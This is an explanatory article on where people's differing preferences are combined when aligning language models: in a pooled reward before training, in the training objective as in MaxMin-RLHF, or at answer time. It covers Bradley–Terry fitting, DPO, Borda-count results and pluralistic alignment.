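# Where to combine people's preferences when aligning an AI model: before training, in the training objective, or when it answers

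## How models learn from preferences, and three places to combine them

A large language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing. This gives the model its abilities, but a model with only this training tends to reproduce whatever was harmful or biased in the writing, as Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Developers then train it further to steer it toward responses that people want. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. For language models, it relies heavily on the judgements of human annotators, who read responses and mark the better ones.

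Annotators disagree, and so do the users of a single model. They differ in politics, religion, taste and need, and a response that helps one group may strike another as evasive or offensive. At some point, several people's preferences have to be combined into one decision, score or behaviour. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, this step is called aggregation. The aggregation rule is the formula or procedure used to combine the preferences, such as an average, a vote or protection of the worst-off. Developers can apply a rule at different stages of building and running a model, and the stage they choose is the rule's placement.

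### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as machine learning. First, an annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, and marks the preferred one. Developers ask for comparisons because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can write rules for it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the starting point of the whole approach.

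Next, developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response y a numerical score r(x, y). To get from choices to scores they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of preferring y to y′ depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

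With a gap of zero, annotators are equally likely to prefer either response. With a gap of 1, they prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Once fitted, the model can score responses that no annotator has read.

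The last step trains the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is a policy, written π. Training searches for the policy that maximises

(average reward of the responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference model from which training started, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response has the top score, even if the reward model's score is wrong.

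This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. The trained policy gives the higher-reward response 73% of their combined probability when β = 1, 98% when β = 0.25, and above 99.99% when β = 0.1. Halpern and colleagues conclude that when the penalty is weak, an error in combining preferences that looks minor in the reward model can shift much of the policy's probability.

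A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. Anyone who knows the trained policy can run the solution backwards and recover the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving only the policy and the reference model. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* describes the optimal policy and the reward model as "two views of the same object". A policy trained with DPO therefore still has an implied reward.

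### What reaches the policy's training

The steps described so far don't determine where different people's judgements are combined. Coyne lists a separate aggregation step, between collecting the judgements and fitting the reward model, for cases where several annotators judged the same output. Designers may then pass on the majority verdict or the percentage on each side. But *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic version of RLHF in which a single evaluator judges each set of responses. In that version there is nothing to aggregate before fitting the reward model, so any conflict between evaluators has to be handled during the fitting.

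Conitzer and colleagues propose several explicit alternatives, some early and some late. A jury could rank the responses, and a voting rule could combine the jurors' rankings into one before developers fit a reward model. Developers could instead fit a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, run it for a representative sample of the population, and combine the predicted ratings into the reward. The system could also simulate a vote each time it answers.

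One test sorts these designs and most others: what reaches the policy's training?

If the training algorithm receives one score that already combines many people's preferences, the combining happened before training. The jury's collective ranking and the combined ratings are both examples of this. They combine preferences at different moments, but both give the algorithm a single number for each response, a pooled reward that doesn't identify whose preferences went into it.

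If signals from several people or groups reach training separately, the training objective has to combine them. For instance, it might keep one reward function per group and maximise the average reward of whichever group is doing worst. The worst-off group can change as the policy changes, so training needs every group's reward function throughout.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues discuss at length, is close to the border between combining before training and combining in the objective. For every pair of responses, it keeps the share of people who prefer one to the other, and it trains a policy to do as well as possible against the strongest rival policy. The shares are already totals over people, but they don't give each response a single score. One majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, even when every person is consistent, and no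 set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The training objective has to resolve it, so the method fits better with combining in the objective, though the shares contain less information about individuals than a set of group rewards would.

The last option is to train each policy on one person's or one group's signal, then combine the trained models' outputs for each answer. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to do this: show a number of responses side by side, distil them into a consensus statement, pick the policy that best matches the user's stated preference, or draw a policy at random from the mixture. The simulated vote proposed by Conitzer and colleagues is an extreme version, because the language model gets no preference training. It generates many candidate responses, models of individual evaluators rate them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

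Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, sort methods by where information about preferences enters a system, which is easy to confuse with where preferences are combined. Developers can put this information in the input, as labels, profiles, example judgements or retrieved feedback, while the model's parameters stay fixed. They can also train it into the parameters of a policy or reward model, or use it to select, reweight or combine outputs. Each choice needs a different check: for inputs, whether the supplied condition brings the model closer to the people it names; for learned parameters, whether the differences carry over to new questions and groups; and for combined outputs, whether the components include the relevant views.

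Methods can be classified by where preferences enter the model or by where they are combined, and two methods can match on one and differ on the other. A pooled reward and a set of group rewards both enter through learned parameters, but they combine people's preferences at different stages. Demographic Pluralism, one of the methods in the survey, prompts a model to produce the perspectives of different demographic groups and then aggregates the predictions, so preferences enter at the input and are combined at the output.

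### Pooled, anonymous comparisons

The test is hardest to apply to DPO. A company could collect comparisons from thousands of annotators, remove their names, and run DPO on all the data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes real datasets in much the same way, as pools of anonymous annotators with very different tastes, values and expertise. No line of code takes an average or counts votes, and there is no reward model to inspect. Yet the result is one policy with one implied reward, so some step must have produced a compromise between the annotators.

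Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, trace it to the Bradley–Terry formula. If each type of user has its own reward function, the share of the population that prefers y to y′ is the average of σ(reward gap) over the types. DPO treats this share as σ of a single reward gap. The two would be equivalent if σ were a straight line, but it flattens at both ends. Once a person is nearly certain to choose a response, caring about it twice as much barely changes the probability, so it barely affects the data.

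*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Its developers train it on feedback from customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of the feedback favours answers without information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to give less of this information. The customers' income is "hidden context" because it affects their choices but is missing from the training data.

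Some invented numbers make the compromise visible. Let 80% of annotators be high-income, with a reward gap of 1 against the grant information, and let 20% be low-income, with a gap of 6 in its favour. Then 27% of the high-income group and nearly all of the low-income group choose it, about 41% overall. Bradley–Terry fitting on these two responses turns 41% into a gap of about 0.34 against the information. The average of the individual gaps is 0.4 in its favour. Training on the pooled data has settled a conflict between the two groups, and it has done so by a rule that nobody selected. (With more than two responses, the resulting ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others.)

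By the test, pooled DPO combines preferences before training, even though the combining may seem to happen in DPO's loss function and no explicit pooled score exists before training begins. The comparisons used in training don't show which person made each one, so the loss has no separate signals to combine. Shirali and colleagues propose a variant that does combine distinguishable signals in the objective. It pairs each comparison with another by the same annotator and uses the pairs to correct the loss for differences between people. The optimiser hardly changes, but the developers keep track of which comparisons came from the same annotator, information that pooling discards.

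### Rule and behaviour are separate choices

Choosing where to combine preferences does not determine the rule for combining them. A developer who wants an average can average the reward functions before training, put a sum of group rewards into the training objective, or average the answer probabilities of separately trained models. A developer can also use different rules at the same place, and they can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give 23 rankings of three options for which the Borda count puts C first, instant-runoff voting puts A first, and ranked pairs puts B first. Any of these methods could produce the collective ranking for a pooled reward. Routine data preparation can also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, replacing the split among annotators with the majority verdict before fitting yields the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how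 many majority contests they win.

Developers also choose how the finished model should behave. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of publicly acceptable opinion. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies, within limits. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

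Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the response should cover expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access. Under steerable pluralism, if a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, its answer must follow that priority coherently. If the population splits 50%, 30% and 20% over the three positions, distributional pluralism requires the model to choose them in those proportions. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a response that lists all three positions doesn't show that half the city holds one of them.

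Existing systems do not pair each behaviour with a single placement. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, connects a large language model to a set of smaller community models, each trained on the writing of one community. The same community models serve all three behaviours, and only the way their outputs are combined changes. For an Overton answer, the large model summarises the community models' comments. For a steered answer, it selects the comment that best fits the requested attribute. For a distributional answer, the system computes a weighted mixture, with weights such as each party's share of registered voters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model with RLHF to give Overton answers, which moves the combining from answer time into training and removes the need for community models and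 a summariser.

### Techniques that work for any target

Where developers combine preferences determines neither the rule for combining them nor the model's behaviour, so the case for one place over another has to rest on other grounds, including engineering. A technique is target-agnostic if it works unchanged for any person's or group's values. The reinforcement learning step in RLHF seems target-agnostic, because a developer can swap one reward function for another without changing the rest of the step. Whether reward fitting is target-agnostic is less clear. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry choosers is not in general a Bradley–Terry chooser, so a method that suits every individual in a group may still misdescribe the group.

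The wider debate is about how far the choice of an alignment target can be separated from the technical work of aligning a model to it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, treats the choice between an individual, a company, a country or all of humanity as a normative question, and how to build an agent aligned to that target as a technical one. But it adds that the cost and reliability of data vary between targets, which can affect which technique is feasible. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), likewise denies that the technical and normative questions are independent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that dividing alignment into these two parts combines several distinct problems and leaves out the institutions on which alignment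 depends.

The choice of placement raises two questions. The first is which placement keeps alignment techniques target-agnostic, so that a method developed and tested for one person's values still works when the target is a divided population. The second is which placement hides value choices in engineering. In the college-admissions example, whether low-income students learned about a grant depended on who supplied the feedback, what the developers recorded about them and the shape of σ, all of which can be mistaken for technical details.

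## The case for combining preferences into one reward before training

A developer who combines preferences before training settles the conflict between people once. Training then runs as it would for one person, so every method built for single-reward RLHF still applies. Anyone who dislikes the outcome knows where the decision was made and can argue for a different rule for combining preferences. Keeping people's preferences apart until the rule is applied also separates two tasks that are easy to confuse: estimating what people prefer, which is a statistical problem, and deciding how much each preference should count, which is a value judgement. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) builds its method around this separation.

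There are also reasons to want a single policy. Shirali and colleagues point out that a deployed model often can't observe which type of user is asking, and that a widely accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, consider cases where a regulator requires one model for everybody.

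### Personal rewards and a rule with a dial

Park and colleagues work out an explicit version. They start from comparisons labelled with the person who made them. Few people supply enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so the method trains one function on everybody's data to turn each response into a short list of features. Each person then gets their own weights on those features, and their reward for a response is the weighted sum. Suppose the language model represents a response with 4,000 numbers, the shared function reduces these to 10, and there are 1,000 annotators. Separate linear rewards would need 4 million weights, while the shared version needs 40,000 for the common function, if it is also linear, and 10,000 for the people.

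The next step turns the personal rewards r₁, …, r_N for a response into one number:

pooled reward = (1/α) · log[(exp(α·r₁) + … + exp(α·r_N)) / N].

The parameter α sets how much weight low and high rewards get. At α = 0, the formula is the plain average. As α falls below zero, low rewards count for more, until only the worst-off person's reward matters. As α rises above zero, high rewards count for more, until only the best-off person's reward matters. Park and colleagues justify this family of formulas with six axioms from social choice theory. They include symmetry, which requires that swapping two people changes nothing, and monotonicity, which requires that the pooled reward rises if one person's reward rises and nobody else's falls. Another axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes the outcome worse. Positive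 values of α violate this principle as economists usually state it, because the formula then scores rewards of 3 and 1 above rewards of 2 and 2. A developer who accepts the axioms in this form would therefore choose an α of zero or below.

An invented example shows how the dial works and a difficulty with it. One person gives response A a reward of 3 and response B a reward of 1. A second person gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1.

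| Rule | Pooled rewards of A and B | The same after adding 5 to both of the second person's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 1.5 and 1: A wins | 4 and 3.5: A wins |
| α = −1 | 0.64 and 1: B wins | 3.57 and 1.69: A wins |
| Worst-off (α → −∞) | 0 and 1: B wins | 3 and 1: A wins |

Comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's rewards, so adding 5 to both of the second person's rewards changes none of that person's choices. The average still ranks the responses the same way, but the other two rules reverse their rankings. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak regularity conditions, a rule that must rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparison data has to be a weighted sum of the rewards, plus perhaps a constant. This excludes rules that protect the worst-off, as well as Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards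 together.

Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because unequal ones need a strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more. Their theorem shows that a developer who wants to protect the worst-off needs a common zero point for everybody's rewards, which comparisons don't provide. It doesn't show that protecting the worst-off is wrong. Park and colleagues make a similar assumption in one of their theorems, where all annotators' rewards share a lower bound.

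Park and colleagues also let annotators spread probabilities over the possible answers, say 60% on one and 40% on the other, instead of picking a winner. This avoids part of the problem because each person's probabilities sum to one, which puts everyone on a common scale. A second family of rules, also controlled by α, combines these probabilities. For each answer, it takes the geometric mean of people's probabilities at α = 0 and the lowest probability at the worst-off end. In both cases it then rescales the results to sum to one. The two families agree if people's probabilities follow from their rewards in the way that Bradley–Terry and its extension to longer lists assume, and if the rewards share that lower bound.

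The training that follows is almost the same as ordinary DPO. For each question, the algorithm samples the winning answer from the pooled probabilities, treats the other answer as the loser, and makes the usual update.

When the rule for combining preferences is explicit, annotators can misreport their preferences to change the result. Suppose one annotator puts 60% on the first of two answers and everyone else puts 20% on it. The worst-off rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, 20% for the first and 40% for the second, and scales them to add up to 100%, which gives one third and two thirds. But if the lone annotator claims to put 13/15 on the first answer, the lowest probability for the second drops to 2/15, and the rule returns the 60% and 40% that the annotator wanted, however many people disagree.

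Park and colleagues respond by proposing payments adapted from auction theory. Each annotator pays for the harm their report does to the others, measured by how much it moves the pooled result away from the others' opinions. Reporting honestly is then each annotator's best strategy, whatever the others do. They suggest that a government could collect these charges as a tax, or that a company could build them into annotators' pay. They acknowledge that most existing RLHF pipelines impose no such charge.

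The experimental support for explicit pooling is thin. Park and colleagues trained rewards for the five most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit post summaries, using 5,373 comparisons from each. Personal rewards built on a shared representation predicted these annotators' choices better than a single reward did, which supports the fitting step. For the pooling step, they combined three rewards for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence at five settings of α, and published sample outputs. These rewards represented quality criteria rather than people, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave if trained on the pooled preferences of people who disagree.

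Rules other than a weighted sum also require retraining whenever their parameters change, as Shapira, Xiong and Singh note in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*. Their method replaces the hard problem of optimizing for such a rule with a series of problems that each use only a weighted sum. They also propose training a small portfolio of policies such that, for any rule in a wide range, one of them is close to the best. Decision-makers could then look at the trade-offs before committing to a definition of social welfare.

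### Choosing the rule, and writing the target as text

The formulas don't determine which setting a developer should choose. Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide such decisions, because researchers in the field have compared voting rules for decades and identified their drawbacks. Its most famous result, Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, concerns rules that turn any collection of individual rankings into one complete and consistent collective ranking. Arrow also required that the group prefer A to B if everyone does, and that its preference between A and B depend only on how individuals rank those two, regardless of what they think of C. Only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, satisfies all these conditions. The usual response is to relax the condition about C, so that other options have some influence on the group's choice between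 A and B. Voting rules differ in what form that influence takes.

Conitzer and colleagues also want developers to choose deliberately whose preferences to combine. Companies have mostly recruited annotators through crowd-work platforms. Statistical methods for choosing citizens' assemblies could produce a more representative group, or the people affected by a system could elect representatives to give feedback on their behalf. Conitzer and colleagues expect such procedures to make systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect better answers on questions of fact, since a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important.

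The pooled target can be a written list of principles instead of a formula. In constitutional AI, a language model uses such a list to judge responses in place of human annotators. The model is given a prompt, some of the principles and two candidate responses, and the probability it assigns to each response becomes training data for the reward model. Researchers at Anthropic wrote the first such constitution in what they called a fairly ad hoc way. Conitzer and colleagues ask how to combine many people's views into a representative text instead, and they point to early work by Ganguli and colleagues (2023) and by OpenAI (2024). In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues also used public input to align a language model.

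A text has an advantage over a reward function because members of the public can read it and object to a line. But it does not fully combine people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is already made by aggregating principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when two principles conflict. If a constitution includes principles of both candour and kindness, the model that judges the responses weighs one against the other case by case.

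### What pooled comparisons compute

Standard RLHF and DPO use none of these explicit rules. On pooled comparisons they follow the Borda count instead, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed. Written as a formula, the count is

Borda(y) = average over rival responses y′ of P(y preferred to y′).

Their theorem is that, with unlimited data and a separate free score for every response, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses exactly by their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues prove this briefly. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each response must equal its average win rate in the data, since otherwise raising or lowering that response's score would improve the fit. The predicted average win rate rises with the score, so a response with a higher score also has a higher win rate. Ernst Zermelo used the same identity in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. Shirali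 and colleagues extend the result to DPO, where the responses with the highest Borda counts gain the most probability relative to the reference model.

Borda has some advantages. It rewards broadly acceptable responses and marks down those that some people love and others detest, though Halpern and colleagues note the standard complaint that this can favour bland answers. In a talk on the result, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of its discoverers explains that the Borda order matches the order of underlying utility under some conditions. But nobody chose the rule, and it gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, just as explicit rules do. Discouraging this with payments like those Park and colleagues propose would require developers to know which annotator reported which preferences.

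The word "average" in the definition hides a further difficulty, because the average runs over whichever rivals happened to be in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of user and three responses. The first type gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4. The second gives them 3, 9 and 4. On average the second response is best, with 5 against 4.5 and 4. Their Bradley–Terry choices look like this:

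| Comparison | Share choosing the first-named response |
|---|---|
| Second response against first | 50.2% |
| First response against third | 57.5% |
| Second response against third | 52.0% |

The second response narrowly beats the first head to head, but the first does better against the third, so which of the first two has the higher Borda count depends on how often the third is sampled. When the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the first two are equally common, the second wins. At 4%, the first wins. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help. Shirali and colleagues also show that the winner can depend on how noisily people choose. When all three responses are equally common, the first wins at the standard noise level and the second wins when the noise doubles. Neither the sampling frequencies nor the noise level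 affects the average reward.

Developers usually sample candidate responses from a language model, so the set of responses being compared depends partly on chance, and the model may produce the same answer in a dozen paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Procaccia and colleagues showing that adding such near-duplicates can change the rewards of unrelated responses. One fix is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so that similar paraphrases share their influence. The developer then has to choose how to measure the distance between two responses, but that choice is easier to inspect than the effects of chance in sampling.

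Shirali and colleagues looked at public opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, including a question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four options ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The respondents were 45% Republican, 48% Democratic and 7% neither, and Shirali and colleagues estimated each group's rewards from its answers using a standard model of choice. With all options sampled equally often, the Borda count put the third option first, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of the unaligned, had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

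That question was chosen as an illustration, so the wider count is more informative. Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, a change in sampling could change the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top choice in 136 (about 9%). For half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling was enough. In fair defense of pooled comparisons, no change in sampling affected the ranking in the other 80% of questions. But survey options are a poor stand-in for chatbot responses, which are far more numerous and aren't sampled evenly.

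### What anonymous data leave out

If Borda is the wrong rule, analysing the same data in a better way can't recover the average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with two or more types of user and any continuous model of how people choose, anonymous comparisons don't determine which response has the highest average reward.

In the college-admissions example, only about 41% of annotators chose the answer with the grant information, although the average reward favoured it. A population in which everyone mildly prefers the answer without it, with a reward gap of 0.34, would also produce about 41%. No number of comparisons between these two answers can distinguish the two populations, even though their average rewards favour opposite answers. Halpern and colleagues report that the worst-case loss from such ambiguity, known as distortion, is at least bounded.

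*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends the argument from the average to the groups. When subgroups conflict, pooled comparisons are not enough to determine both how large each group is and what it wants. The paper simulates two subgroups with opposite preferences over five attributes of a response. A reward model fitted to the pooled data learned weights close to zero, as if people had no preference about any of the attributes. It predicted the pooled choices well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but its error within each subgroup was about eight times higher, at 0.06 to 0.07. As the difference between the groups increased, the ratio of subgroup error to pooled error grew from 1.08 to 4.32.

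The data are synthetic and the conflict is deliberately stark, so the numbers are weak evidence about deployed models. The practical warning still applies, because a developer who checks only the overall fit sees a good result. *Position* therefore asks researchers to disclose which subgroups their data contain, how well the model fits each one, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on the assumed mix of groups.

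A small amount of information about annotators changes the picture. Suppose half of all choices go to each of two responses. Everybody may be indifferent, or the population may consist of two convinced camps. If developers could ask the same people again, indifferent ones would repeat their answer half the time and convinced ones nearly always. So it helps to know that two comparisons came from one person, even if the developers never learn who that person is. Shirali and colleagues use this in their paired variant of DPO, training a model to predict how likely one person is to give both answers. From this they estimate V, the variance of the reward gap across people, and adjust DPO's prediction of the share who prefer a response:

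σ(h) becomes σ(h) + ½ · σ″(h) · V,

where h is the policy's implied reward gap and σ″ measures how sharply σ bends at that point. The correction is only approximate, but they also prove that without information about annotators no estimator of the usual kind can recover V, so even this much is out of reach for anonymous data. In a small simulated world with three types of user, ordinary DPO preferred responses in the middle, while the best policy for the average reward preferred those on either side. The corrected version preferred the sides too.

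The average reward can be learned exactly from much richer data, in which one member of every type labels each pair. The odds that they all choose y rather than all choosing y′ are the product of their individual odds, and under Bradley–Terry each person's odds are the exponential of that person's reward gap. The product is therefore the exponential of the sum of the gaps, which equals the average gap times the number of types. As a result, a version of DPO that learns only from unanimous labels finds the right policy. However, Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this general form that finds the right policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree, which is awkward for a method meant to handle disagreement.

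They tested the unanimous-label method by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3-8B language model for three artificial types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, unanimous labels raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains are modest, and the reward model trained on anonymous labels was already fairly accurate.

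Two comparisons per person may allow more than a correction. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each annotator identify the whole distribution of types. A developer can then optimise any welfare function, including those that favour the worst-off. These results are compatible with the theorem that only weighted sums are well defined because they rest on different assumptions. They use rewards that are linear in known features, with no free constant for each person, which gives everyone a common zero point.

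### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

Fitting a single reward can contradict a preference that everyone shares, even when developers know who made each comparison. If everyone prefers one response to another, the reward should rank it higher, a property called unanimity or Pareto optimality. Borda has this property because the preferred response also beats every rival that the other one beats. But the Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently, while a real reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under this constraint, a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference.

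More flexible rewards can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable limits on their parameters. In their construction, two blocs of voters, one twice as large as the other, disagree about every pair of responses but one. The two responses in the agreed pair lie very close together in the model's representation, so ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit. The reward that best fits all the disputed pairs puts the agreed pair in the wrong order. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

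These are worst cases, constructed to prove that the failure is possible, so they don't show how often a real reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy also have constitutional methods in mind, so they treat principles rather than people as the voters. A handful of principles may well agree on a pair of responses, which a large crowd of annotators rarely will. The failure then means that a response can earn a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

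Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy changes the data and keeps the training method. Each comparison corresponds to an arrow in the model's representation, from the worse response to the better. Directions that appear often, or with long arrows, have the most influence on the fitted reward. If the arrows cover all directions evenly and have equal length, a linear reward respects unanimity, provided at least two voters differ. Even coverage with unequal lengths isn't enough. Rescaling the lengths is easy, but evening out the directions may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. The guarantee covers only linear rewards so far. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that following the majority is always desirable.

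### What defenders can still say

Defenders of pooling can accept these results. The pooled reward follows Borda count, depends on stray responses and fails to recover the average reward because it is fitted to comparisons that don't record who made them. A developer who fits a reward for each person and combines them by a stated rule avoids all three problems, as long as the personal rewards are accurate. Shirali and colleagues recommend a version of this in practice: learn a reward for each type of user, average them, relabel the comparisons with the average, and run any standard method on the result. Explicit pooling also helps with unanimity, because if every personal reward ranks one response above another, any monotonic rule will too. Fitting a personal reward can still go wrong, and Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with a single voter where a cap on the size of the reward's weights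 reverses one of that voter's preferences.

The defence depends on knowing which person gave each answer. Dataset builders often have this information, and the Reddit summaries came with an identifier for each annotator, but the identifiers are only useful if each person answers enough questions. The five annotators in the experiment by Park and colleagues were the most prolific in the dataset. For everyone else, a developer has to rely on a shared representation or group people into types. If the developer groups people, the grouping determines which disagreements reach the rule.

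Shapira and colleagues learn a collection of reward functions from anonymous data, so that the fraction scoring one response above another matches the fraction of annotators who prefer it. This method preserves how many people disagree but can't recover how much they care, so a developer who wants to use the average, or to protect the worst-off, still needs to know which answers came from the same person.

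## The case for combining preferences in the training objective

A pooled reward scores each response without regard to what else the policy produces or how often, but some goals for a divided population depend on the policy's whole mix of responses. A developer may want every group to do tolerably well overall. A policy that alternates between two groups' favourite answers can achieve this, even though each answer on its own fails one of the groups. Or the developer may want a question that splits people three ways to get all three answers in fair proportions. To meet goals like these, training has to track how each group fares as the policy changes. Even perfectly accurate personal rewards don't help if a formula merges them into one score first.

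Maximising a single score also reduces the variety of responses. With a weak KL penalty, the model nearly always gives the top-scoring response, even when others score almost as well. A stronger penalty restores some variety, but Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) object in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that it does this by pulling the policy back towards the pretrained model, which may not be aligned.

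### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduce the idea of training a language model for its worst-off group. They first prove that a single reward must serve some groups badly. Their lower bound on a group's loss grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

Their method needs comparisons labelled with the person who made them, but not with that person's group. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose reward model gives that person's recorded choices the highest probability, then refits each reward model to the choices of its group's current members. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique for data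 with hidden categories.

Training then searches for the policy π that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group under π) − β · KL(π, π₀).

At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest, and makes an ordinary RLHF update using only that group's reward. If another group then has the lowest average, the next update uses that group's reward instead.

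In the first experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote positive but long-winded reviews when trained on a single reward. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short. This was an easy test because neither group cared about the other's criterion, so a short, positive review could satisfy everyone.

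The second experiment used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Each of three datasets mixed 60 simulated users from two groups with different tastes, and the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. On one dataset, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is below chance. The next table shows how often GPT-4 judged that each trained model satisfied each group better than the original Tulu2-7B did.

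| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second dataset | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third dataset | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the groups from an even mix of users, so the middle column is a closer comparison than the last, where single rewards look very weak. In the middle column, MaxMin-RLHF is ahead in all six cases, by margins from less than one point to eight. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts, so chance could move it by several points.

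GPT-4 was playing two distinct characters, and the algorithm was set to look for two groups. With real annotators, the number of groups is unknown, and it matters because a minority inside a larger group has no reward of its own and so gets no protection. Developers can define the groups by hand, say by nationality or religion, but then they are deciding who gets a separate reward. Comparisons between two responses may also contain too little information to find hidden groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024) argues that annotators need to judge three responses at a time.

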